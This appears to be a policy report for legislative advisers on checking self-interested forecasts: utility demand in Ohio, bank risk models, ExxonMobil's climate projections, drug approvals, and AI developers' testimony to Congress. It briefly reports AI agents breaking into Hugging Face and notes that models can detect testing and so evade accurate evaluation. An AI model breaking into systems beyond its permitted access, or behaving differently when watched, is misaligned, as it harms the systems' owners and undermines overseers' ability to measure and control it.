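Data centres have made this problem much larger. A developer who wants to build one 500-megawatt data centre can ask three utilities to connect it, then build wherever the power arrives first. As long as requests cost little, the developer has little reason to make only one. Each request comes from a real company, but if all three utilities add it to their forecasts, planners will expect 1,500 megawatts of demand when only 500 will appear.

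Ohio provides the clearest test of how many data centres' requests for power are serious. By the summer of 2025, AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, had stopped accepting new data centres because so many had applied. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reports that 50 customers had asked for 30 gigawatts, roughly three times New York City's peak demand. In July 2025 the state's utility regulator ordered AEP Ohio to introduce a tariff with special terms for data centres (PUCO, 2025).

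AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new projects of 25 megawatts or more. A developer must first own, lease or hold an option on a specific site and pay for a study, which costs $100,000 for the largest projects. A developer that goes ahead signs a contract for up to 12 years and must pay for most of the power it reserves, even if it doesn't use it. For example, a company that reserves 200 megawatts and uses 100 must pay for 170 once its initial build-up is over. A company can leave only after five years at full capacity, and then owes three more years of minimum charges. Companies without strong credit and plenty of cash must put up security equal to half the minimum charges for the whole contract.

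New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports the result, citing a letter the utility sent to its regulator in February 2026.

| Stage | What the developer had to do | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tariff | Ask for a connection | More than 30 gigawatts |
| Study | Control a site and pay up to $100,000 | 13.0 gigawatts |
| Contract | Accept minimum payments and exit fees | 5.6 gigawatts |

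More than half of the demand disappeared when developers had to control a site and pay a fee that is tiny compared with the cost of a data centre, and more than half of the rest disappeared when they had to sign an agreement. Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) quotes AEP Ohio as saying the terms had filtered out "more speculative or uncertain" projects, as it had intended.

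Some of the missing projects may have been real. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the free-market Buckeye Institute, argues that the tariff risks driving data centres to other states. If a developer took a real project to Indiana, the smaller figure is a better forecast for Ohio but a poor guide to national demand. The institute also expects Ohio's data centres to use up to 3.7 gigawatts by 2030, based on signed agreements, while AEP Ohio counts 17.9 gigawatts under agreement. The two figures may cover different customers and dates, and AEP Ohio's includes 12.2 gigawatts that developers signed for before the tariff existed. Those older contracts are currently exempt from the new terms, so developers have accepted the terms for only about a third of the total.

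Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast* describes a complaint by the Ohio Manufacturers' Association that the utility's 13-gigawatt forecast was at least 3.3 gigawatts too high. Manufacturers help pay for the grid, so they gain from a lower forecast, but they were right to doubt this one. It fell by more than 6.6 gigawatts when developers had to sign contracts. Their other objection, that AEP Ohio was treating the 85 percent minimum charge as guaranteed demand, still applies. The charge settles who pays for unused power lines, but a data centre can pay for 170 megawatts and use only 100.

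Nobody yet knows how accurate the 5.6-gigawatt forecast will be, because the projects are due to enter service in 2030 or shortly before. Toll road owners overestimated traffic even with their own money at stake, which is a reason for caution. Making forecasters pay for mistakes discourages careless and dishonest forecasts, but it does not eliminate optimism or stop the most optimistic bidder from winning.

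### Who pays when the forecast is wrong

The parent company, American Electric Power, gave investors a much larger number on the same day that its Ohio subsidiary wrote to the regulator. Its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, said it had contracts for 56 gigawatts of new demand by 2030 across its territory. Megaproject's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* notes that this was twice the previous autumn's total. Fehrman called the demand "not speculative" because signed customer agreements supported all of it. About 36 gigawatts were in Texas, where the agreements were "letters of agreement", according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

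A letter of agreement can be a serious commitment. In Ohio, a customer who signs one and then cancels must repay the full cost of the new lines. An adviser who hears that demand is "signed" therefore needs to know what the customer has committed to. In September 2026, the Texas utility commission adopted less demanding connection rules for large customers. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and gave developers longer to meet their deadlines.

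Commissions in Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia have also approved such terms for large customers of AEP's utilities. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that similar measures are spreading across the country, but that the way utilities earn their profits is complicating the effort. A utility that gains from building has little reason to examine its customers' plans closely. In November, regional grid operators also sent the federal energy regulator proposals for large customers. According to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026), some of these would have customers bring their own generating capacity, which would show how much power they expect to use.

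Households can pay for an inflated forecast before the data centres it predicts are built. PJM Interconnection runs the grid across all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. It holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years, and it uses a demand forecast to decide how much capacity to buy. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reports that PJM's market monitor and state consumer advocates asked it to postpone its December 2026 auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

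Flyvbjerg and colleagues blamed a similar arrangement for the rail forecasts. When a national government offers grants only for railways, a city that forecasts few passengers loses the grant, while a city that forecasts too many spends national money. They proposed grants that cities could use for any kind of transport, so that spending on a railway would leave less for other projects the city wanted. They also wanted independent reviewers to check each forecast against the record of similar projects, a method called reference class forecasting, and governments to publish the results.

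When an AI developer forecasts the industry's need for electricity, such as Anthropic's figure of 50 gigawatts, a committee can ask how much of it customers have contracted for and what they would owe if they used only half. The best starting point for public spending is the part customers would pay a large penalty for not using. For the rest, the committee can ask the developer to share the cost of building early.

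## Checking the record: what firms forecast about their own harms

A company forecasting the harm its own business may do usually gains from a low forecast, whereas a company that wants to build a railway or a power line gains from a high forecast of demand. Banks, oil companies and drug makers have all made forecasts that bear on such harm, and researchers have compared many of them with what happened. These cases are the nearest match to an AI developer telling a committee how dangerous its models are, because a frank estimate could have cost the company money.

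### Banks and their trading losses

Regulators require banks to hold capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. For large banks, the amount depends partly on their own risk models. A bank that trades in financial markets reports its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. The rules then scale that figure up to cover ten days and multiply it by at least three.

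Under this formula, a bank that reported a value at risk of $50 million would need about $474 million of capital. If it reported $40 million instead, it would need about $95 million less. The lower figure would also be wrong more often. If the bank's daily results followed a bell curve, it would lose more than $40 million on about three days in 100, compared with one day in 100 for losses above $50 million.

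Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for such errors in the published accounts of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. They used 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013 to measure how often each bank lost more than its reported figure. Accurate figures would be exceeded on 1% of trading days, or about 0.63 times a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter over the whole period, but 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis, from 2007 to 2009. Their figures overstated risk before the crisis and greatly understated it during the crisis, when regulators most needed accurate figures.

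A market crash can cause breaches even at a bank that forecasts honestly, so the researchers looked at which banks had them. They compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. After a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a typical swing, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the average. Poor modelling alone should cause breaches whether or not a bank is short of capital.

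One could object that a bank caught out by the crisis would lose capital and have an outdated model at the same time. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the penalty for repeated breaches. A bank with up to four breaches in a year avoids it, while a fifth brings closer scrutiny and higher costs. A bank with four breaches has a strong reason to report carefully, and a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Their models may have been somewhat worse, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

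The sample is small, and a few banks had very bad quarters (UBS had 25 breaches in one). The study also cannot show that anyone decided to lower a figure, but it does offer a likely mechanism. Reported risk should rise after markets become more volatile, and it rose less at banks that were short of capital, as it would if those banks chose to assume calmer markets in their models.

### German banks and their borrowers

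Since 2007 large banks have also been able to use their own models for ordinary loans. A bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a lower probability lets the bank hold less capital. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the results in Germany, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012.

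Only 45 of 1,603 German banks adopted the new approach, but they accounted for about half of the loans. Supervisors approved their models one group of loans at a time, which created a natural experiment. A bank's estimates for some loans determined how much capital it needed, while the estimates it reported for other loans had no effect yet.

| | Loans where the estimate set the capital | Loans where it did not |
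|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks rated the first group as safer, but its borrowers defaulted more often. Their estimates for that group were too low in all five years. For the second group, the estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

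The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates that different banks made for the same company in the same year. Estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement were 22 to 29 percent lower. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

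The banks seem to have known that the loans they reported as safer were riskier, since they charged higher interest on them. But the study is not about outright fraud, and the banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when the rules changed. The error was worst among new loans. Compared with loans from the year before, the banks underestimated defaults on loans from the first year of the new rules by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 and about 1 point more in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a loan officer who hears that a borrower's management is failing has less reason to record it if doing so would raise the bank's capital requirement.

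The models used to set capital were also better at identifying which borrowers would default. A company with an excellent model can therefore still give a committee a figure that is too low.

Two other results are relevant to writing a rule. Banks' underestimates were larger under the version of the rules that let them estimate more of the inputs themselves. They were smaller for the few borrowers with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because a supervisor could easily compare the bank's estimate with that rating.

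### ExxonMobil and global warming

In 2015 journalists found internal memos in which scientists at the oil company Exxon had warned executives about global warming since the late 1970s. To check the company's forecasts, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by scientists at Exxon and later ExxonMobil. They found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners, and had passed on the other four from outside research.

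The researchers counted a projection as accurate if it matched observed warming within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 were accurate by that test. Two of the other six were too high and four were too low. Other ways of counting, such as adjusting for the difference between assumed and actual carbon dioxide levels, put the accurate share at up to 83 percent. The scientists' projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government models from the same era.

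Supran and colleagues also scored each projection against a forecast of no warming, with 100 percent for a perfect match. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67 percent and the independent models averaged 69 percent. The three projections NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. Allowing for carbon dioxide and other influences on the climate widens Hansen's range to 28 to 81 percent. The company's scientists were therefore about as good as independent ones, but not clearly better.

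In public, the company's executives described the same science as guesswork.

| Question | What the company's scientists found | What the company told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Can models predict warming? | Projections from 1977 to 2003, mostly accurate | 1999: "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation" |
| When will human-caused warming be detectable? | Around 2000, in documents from 1979 to 1985 | 2004: uncertainties still limit any judgement of the human role |
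| How much does it matter whether carbon dioxide reaches 600 or 450 parts per million? | 1.3°C of extra warming, from a 1982 projection | 2015: unknown, because "the models simply are not that good" |

An internal Exxon memo from 1988 described the company's approach: "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". Yet the ranges projected by its own scientists excluded zero warming. Supran and colleagues calculated that those projections had an uncertainty of about plus or minus 21 percent, compared with 16 percent for projections by independent academics.

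Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, so an adviser should ask what they gain too. But their main result is easy to check, because anyone can compare the old graphs with temperature records. The selection of documents is a weaker point, because the internal ones are those that journalists, researchers or the company have made public, and memos with worse projections may still be in the files. The company's scientists published five of the 12 documents containing projections in peer-reviewed literature, so a diligent committee could have found that the executives were contradicting their own researchers.

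According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), tobacco companies in the 1950s ran research that confirmed the harm from smoking while paying for public statements that stressed doubt.

### Forecasting badly and reporting selectively

A company can mislead a regulator by honestly passing on a bad forecast or by misreporting a good one. ExxonMobil's scientists forecast well, but its executives reported selectively. The banks are harder to classify, because their models did produce the low figures, but the errors were larger when the banks benefited more from them.

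The remedy for bad forecasting is to score forecasts against what happens. A bank's value-at-risk estimate is tested every trading day, so supervisors soon learn whether it is too low. Scoring would have achieved little with ExxonMobil, because its executives told the public that nobody could forecast global warming, which left no forecast to score.

Legislatures can remedy selective reporting by getting access to what the company's own experts wrote. This access matters most for rare disasters, because scoring forecasts of them takes too long. Suppose a developer tells a committee that each new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident, while its safety staff put the chance at 5 percent. If the next 20 models cause no accident, either figure could still be right, since that result has an 82 percent chance under the first and a 36 percent chance under the second. A committee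 that had read the staff estimate would have known about the gap before the first release.

Access to a company's internal files doesn't help when the company is wrong or doesn't know about a problem. Reading OpenAI's files would not have revealed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in the days before the company found out. Companies may also write less down once they expect legislators to read it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers, who can report what nobody wrote down, and for outside researchers who test models.

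An adviser can often tell which problem a company has by looking for the signs that gave the banks away.

- The company's errors grow when a higher figure would cost it more.
- Its estimates are lower than those of others who assess the same risk but have nothing to gain.
- Its own conduct implies a higher risk than its testimony. The German banks' interest rates did this. A developer might do it by telling legislators that a model is unlikely to break into computer systems while forbidding its own staff to run it on a machine with internet access.

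A member can also ask directly, in a question for the record: "What is the highest estimate of this risk that your staff put in writing in the past year, and who received it?"

### When the company owes the evidence

A forecast also can't be scored if the evidence is never produced, and sometimes the company that made the forecast has to produce it. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious illness before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or better. The company has to show an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It then has to run a confirmatory trial by an agreed date while doctors prescribe the drug.

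By the end of 2021 the FDA had granted accelerated approval to 278 drug applications. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those had missed their original completion date. Four were between 5 and almost 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

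A company can appear to be on time because its deadline has moved. In a more favourable count, *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* looked at 30 approvals whose confirmation had been pending for more than 3.2 years, the usual time to complete it, and classed 22 as on schedule. Only 10 of those were on their original schedule, and the other 12 were on time because their deadlines had moved. An adviser tracking a developer's promise to finish a safety test should therefore keep the first date on file.

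The American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports on 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, each followed for more than five years. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 22 percent, 15 percent still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years, and the FDA had given the remaining 63 percent regular approval. But only 43 percent of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit. At least nine therefore won regular approval without showing one, and a deadline does little good if the regulator accepts a disappointing result.

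A long delay in finishing a promised study can be evidence that a product's benefits are small. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 approvals of cancer drugs, found that drugs with the largest benefits tended to finish their trials soonest. The study covers only drugs that eventually won regular approval, so it may understate how strongly a long delay suggests a small benefit. Congress has since given the FDA more power to require that a trial be under way before approval, and companies must report their progress every six months, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. A legislature could likewise require an AI developer to start a promised safety study before releasing the model.

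### How AI developers differ

Bommasani and colleagues drew on the oil and tobacco cases in a report advising California on AI. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. They recommend that policymakers "trust but verify" by using developers' expertise and having independent experts check their claims. They misdescribe one piece of evidence, writing that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled warming "with 63%-83% accuracy". That range is the share of projections that were accurate, and does not measure how close each one came.

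They also say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as oil or tobacco companies. Some AI developers publicly warn about their own products, which ExxonMobil's executives did not do. In February 2025 Anthropic forecast a "substantial probability" that its next model might need stronger safeguards against people using it to make weapons. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In April OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

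An adviser cannot assume that developers' estimates of harm are too low, as a bank supervisor might with banks' estimates, because developers can gain from warnings as well as from reassurance. Anthropic's forecast is also some evidence of candour, since acting on it took effort. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided what the results meant, and no law attached a penalty to those results. The German banks' estimates were reasonably accurate for loans where they had no effect on capital, but too low for loans where they did. A developer's record of voluntary warnings is therefore a poor guide to what it will report once a law makes high estimates expensive.

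Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler rules, which leave companies less discretion, may work better. A simple rule for AI might apply to every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever its developer thinks of the risk. It would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The older bank rules had the same weakness, because they required the same capital for safe and risky loans in one category, which encouraged banks to choose the risky ones. A legislature could use computing power to decide which models need testing, then have an outside tester measure the danger.

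Developers can also warn about AI in general while disclosing little about particular models. A 2024 index scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed, and they averaged 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for information about their efforts to reduce them. A committee that hears a general warning should still ask for the test results on the model the company is about to release.

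AI developers may also forecast badly without hiding anything. Bommasani and colleagues note that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a test may underestimate the harm a model could do in use. The developer would then in good faith report a figure that is too low, and its internal documents would not reveal the error.

Hansen and other independent scientists could make a good forecast of global warming from public data, so Congress did not need ExxonMobil's files to get one. Outsiders cannot forecast the harms of an unreleased AI model from public data in the same way. Legislators therefore need access to AI developers' tests and internal estimates more than they needed access to ExxonMobil's.

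## How AI developers' forecasts to legislatures turned out

AI developers have their own forecasting record to compare with those of banks and oil companies. They have given forecasts to the US Congress since at least 2016, when makers of self-driving cars testified, and most of the deadlines in those early forecasts have passed. Chatbot companies began testifying in 2023, and several of their forecasts had deadlines in 2025 and 2026.

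### Self-driving cars

Engineers rank self-driving cars by level. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no supervision in certain places and conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

Google gave Congress no date for launching a public self-driving car service. *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* (Urmson, 2016), given to senators in March 2016, reported that the company had 56 test cars, each with a test driver aboard, which had covered 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode. Urmson, who led the technical work, said Google would bring the cars into the world "if the technology develops as we hope". He had been bolder in a public talk a year earlier, when he said his elder son, then 11, would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years and that his team was committed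 to making sure he never needed one.

General Motors was just as careful at the same hearing. Ableson (2016) said in *Statement to U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science & Transportation* that sensors and computers needed "significant technological advancements" before everyone could use fully autonomous cars. He expected controlled ride-sharing projects to come first. He did give a date for a simpler product, the hands-free motorway system Super Cruise, which arrived in 2017 as he had forecast.

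Volvo gave the most precise forecast. In February 2017 Anders Karrberg, its head of government affairs, told a House subcommittee that the first self-driving Volvo would be an XC90 SUV. He said Volvo would offer it to customers in selected cities in the United States, Europe and China in 2021, and that it would drive unsupervised only on designated commuter roads. He repeated the date when the chairman questioned him, according to the House transcript. Volvo had no such car on sale by the end of 2021 and still does not sell one.

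GM and Toyota testified alongside Volvo and gave no date for removing the driver. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, told the chairman there was "no definitive date" for any of the steps. A committee that judged witnesses only by the dates they missed would rank the vaguest ones highest, because they gave no dates to miss.

Lyft, the ride-hailing company, told the same hearing that it aimed to run a pilot in a major city that year in which customers could ride in an autonomous car. It began one in Boston in December 2017, with a partner company's engineer at the wheel to take over if necessary. That met the goal as Lyft worded it. Five months before the hearing, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, had written in a public essay that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Both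 forecasts were badly wrong, and Lyft's witness did not repeat either to Congress.

The carmakers' trade association was the most cautious. In *Statement of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers*, Bainwol (2017) spoke for twelve manufacturers that had made 80 percent of the cars on American roads. He told senators in June 2017 that Level 5 cars would not be on sale until 2025 at the earliest and would be the majority on US roads in roughly three decades, according to The Register's *You're all too skeptical of super-duper self-driving cars, apparently* (2017). He was right that none would be on sale before 2025, and nobody sells one as of December 2026. But that forecast was easy to get right, because only an early arrival could have proved it wrong. He also said that Level 3 systems could appear within a year. Mercedes-Benz won the first state approval for one in the United States in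 2023.

Waymo, the company that Google's project became, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. It now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, over 190 times the distance Urmson reported for cars with a driver. But California barred Waymo from freeways in November after several of its cars entered a construction closure, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide.

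The technology did arrive, but from a company that had promised Congress no date, and as a taxi service in certain cities instead of a car customers could own. Committee members had sometimes been more certain than the witnesses. At the February 2017 hearing Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, quoted a news article that called self-driving cars "an inevitability" and added that "we know they're coming to the marketplace". An adviser who now hears that a technology is certain to come should ask who will sell it, where and to whom, because the 2017 forecasts were wrong on those points.

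### Biological attacks

In July 2023 Amodei gave senators the best-known forecast of harm an AI developer has made to a legislature. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could supply the specialist knowledge that most people would need to make a biological weapon. They found that the models of the time could supply some of it, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei wrote that extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would supply all the missing pieces "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". The forecast therefore covered systems expected between July 2025 and July 2026.

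Amodei's written statement included the condition about guardrails. His spoken statement, which Hendrix transcribed, kept the two-to-three-year window and the "substantial risk" but left out the condition. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had read the written statements and opened the hearing by saying that several witnesses had put the timeline "at two years", and that it might be shorter. He shortened Amodei's two to three years to two, and treated a risk that AI would have a capability as a date for seeing the danger itself.

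Amodei called his extrapolation straightforward, and the part about the growing power of AI systems was. He measured a system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was roughly doubling every year. Together, the slowest rates give growth of about 5.7 times a year, or 32 times in two years. The fastest give 20 times a year, or 8,000 times in three years. But the arithmetic doesn't show how much power a model needs before it can supply a missing piece of biology. Amodei relied on the six-month study for that step. The committee saw the study only in outline, though he offered any senator a more detailed private briefing.

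A conditional forecast is hard to check once someone acts on it. If an engineer warns that a town will flood unless it builds a wall, and the town builds one, the town staying dry is not evidence that the engineer was wrong. But people can still measure how high the river rose against the wall. Similarly, they can test what an AI model could do without its safeguards.

Developers' own classifications of their models are one such measurement. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 two months before the period Amodei had forecast began, without proof that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies acted at about the time Amodei had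 named, but because they could not rule out a dangerous capability they had not proven.

Controlled trials have had more mixed results. In one that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4, people using the model scored about two and a half times as high on written plans for acquiring a weapon as people who had only the internet. The groups were small, and the trial tested only written plans. A larger trial in the summer of 2025 had 153 novices do practical laboratory work over several weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that about 5 percent of those with AI completed the main series of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. With the tasks pooled, the best estimate was that AI made success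 about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of 0.7 to 2.6 included no effect.

The two results are compatible, because laboratory work requires more than knowing what to do. If the missing pieces include practical skill, the results count against the claim that AI could supply all of them by the summer of 2025. Amodei's wording suggests that he mainly meant knowledge, since he described the obstacle as steps that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The trials are also weak evidence about July 2026, when the window closed, because models had improved a great deal by then.

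Not every developer uses safeguards, so the forecast can also be tested against models without them. Clark told the House committee in June 2025 that the updated R1, DeepSeek's freely downloadable model, had refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. Two Claude 4 models had refused 12 and 13. If R1's successors stayed about six months behind the best American models, as Clark estimated R1 was, a downloadable model roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4 would have appeared around the end of 2025, within the period Amodei forecast and possibly without Opus 4's protections. Amodei had warned in 2023 that bad actors could repurpose open models if those became powerful enough.

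The adviser should therefore not mark this forecast right or wrong. Two leading developers came close enough to the danger to act on it, roughly when Amodei said they might, but the 2025 trials did not show that AI turned novices into competent laboratory workers. The absence of an AI-assisted attack would not settle whether he was right either, because he forecast a capability, and most people who could do such harm never try.

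### Jobs

Two months before Amodei's testimony, Altman appeared before the same Senate subcommittee. Blumenthal told him that his own biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs and asked whether Altman shared the concern. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Altman's reply was mostly hopeful. He expected "significant impact on jobs" but said its exact form was very difficult to predict. He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create new ones "that we believe will be much better". He gave no number, occupation or date.

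Altman's written answers to the questions for the record, sent in June 2023, did not fill those gaps, because they contain no employment forecast. Altman mentions people losing work only when discussing artists, writers and other creators, some of whom, he reported, feared being replaced while others did not. He wrote that OpenAI "does not want to replace creators", which is a statement of intent, not a forecast.

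A news site ran the headline *OpenAI CEO says AI chatbots will ‘entirely automate away some jobs’* before Altman's hearing had ended (Capelouto, 2023). The article also reported his forecast of better new jobs, but the headline mentioned only the losses. Someone who remembers only the headline will think Altman made a gloomy forecast, when his main message was that he was "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be".

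Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at the same hearing, disagreed with that optimism. He warned that new technologies had always created new jobs in the past but that this one would be different. He thought AGI would replace a large share of human work in "maybe let's say" 50 years, though he said nobody knew whether the change would take 10 years or 100. Altman agreed that very powerful systems would change the landscape, but expected people to keep finding new things to do. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he put AGI within four years. If he is right, his own 2023 answer implies that the period in which AI is only "good at doing tasks, not jobs" is nearly over.

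Labour data since then partly fit both men's expectations. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, the month before Altman testified, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to hires that companies never made, and suggests AI as a possible cause.

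Other causes could explain some of the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies had hired unusually fast during the pandemic. Use of AI at work is also still uneven. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16 percent of US employees used it daily in the third quarter of 2026. A committee can reasonably believe that AI has removed some white-collar work, but that half of Altman's forecast was easy to meet, since "some jobs" would be true if AI replaced a single occupation. Altman never offered a measure of "much better", so to test the other half, the committee would have to choose one, such as pay in occupations that did not exist in 2023.

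At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley misstated a forecast as he repeated it. He told Christina Montgomery of IBM that her company had announced it was "potentially laying off 7,800 people" because of AI, and said this wasn't speculative. Two weeks earlier, IBM's chief executive had said that the company would pause hiring for jobs that AI could do, and that AI might replace about 30 percent of its 26,000 back-office roles over five years. The 7,800 was a forecast for 2028 of vacancies that IBM might leave unfilled. If the Burning Glass study is right, most of the missing white-collar jobs also disappeared through unfilled vacancies, which a committee watching for layoffs would not have noticed.

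### Fifty gigawatts of electricity

Clark wrote that Washington would have to build "50 gigawatts of net new generation capacity by 2027" if American industry was to be well placed to lead. The government counts power stations, but the figure is still hard to check as a forecast because it describes what the country needs rather than what it will do, and private companies, not Washington, build most American power plants. The deadline is also unclear, because "by 2027" could mean before the year begins, which is less than four weeks away, or before it ends.

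The biggest gap in the testimony is that Clark did not say who the power was for. Three months earlier, Anthropic's submission to the White House had asked for 50 additional gigawatts dedicated to the AI industry. Without that restriction, the number is not large. The US Energy Information Administration reported in February 2026 that power developers had added 53 gigawatts of capacity of all kinds in 2025 and planned to add 86 more in 2026.

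| How the adviser reads "50 gigawatts" | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| New capacity of any kind, for any customer | Added in 2025 alone |
| The same, after subtracting plants that close | Probably reached in 2026 |
| The same, without batteries, which store power but don't generate it | Likely before the end of 2027 |
| Capacity dedicated to AI | Very unlikely by the end of 2026 |

The last row is based on the size of today's data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, ranked Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. Fifty gigawatts would supply about 53 sites of that size, not counting power for cooling. The first row overstates what the new capacity can supply, because most of it was solar panels and batteries. Data centres run day and night, but a solar farm averages only about a quarter of its maximum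 output.

In July 2025, less than a month after Clark testified, Anthropic's report *Build AI in America* moved the date to 2028. It estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by then. The change may reflect better analysis, but a committee relying only on the testimony would still be planning for 2027.

A forecast of what a country needs in order to lead can be proved wrong only if the country falls short and leads anyway, which may be happening. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. It attributed the gap to a shortage of chips, not electricity, which China has in abundance. This is some evidence that American leadership in 2026 depended less on new power plants than Clark's figure implied, though the lead could narrow if electricity becomes the main limit.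 The adviser should treat the forecast as unresolved until the end of 2027 and note beside it which of the four readings Anthropic accepts.

### What regulation would do

AI developers disagreed about SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the most advanced models. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to have outside auditors check their safety practices. Developers could also have been sued if they neglected precautions and a model caused a catastrophe. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. By then, Anthropic mildly favoured the amended version.

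Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can say which company was right. The forecast was conditional on a law that never took effect, like the chemical company's warning about a vinyl chloride limit that OSHA did not adopt.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later and which took effect on 1 January 2026, is a tempting substitute. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. In the law's first year, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco and kept releasing flagship models. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 12 times that of a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

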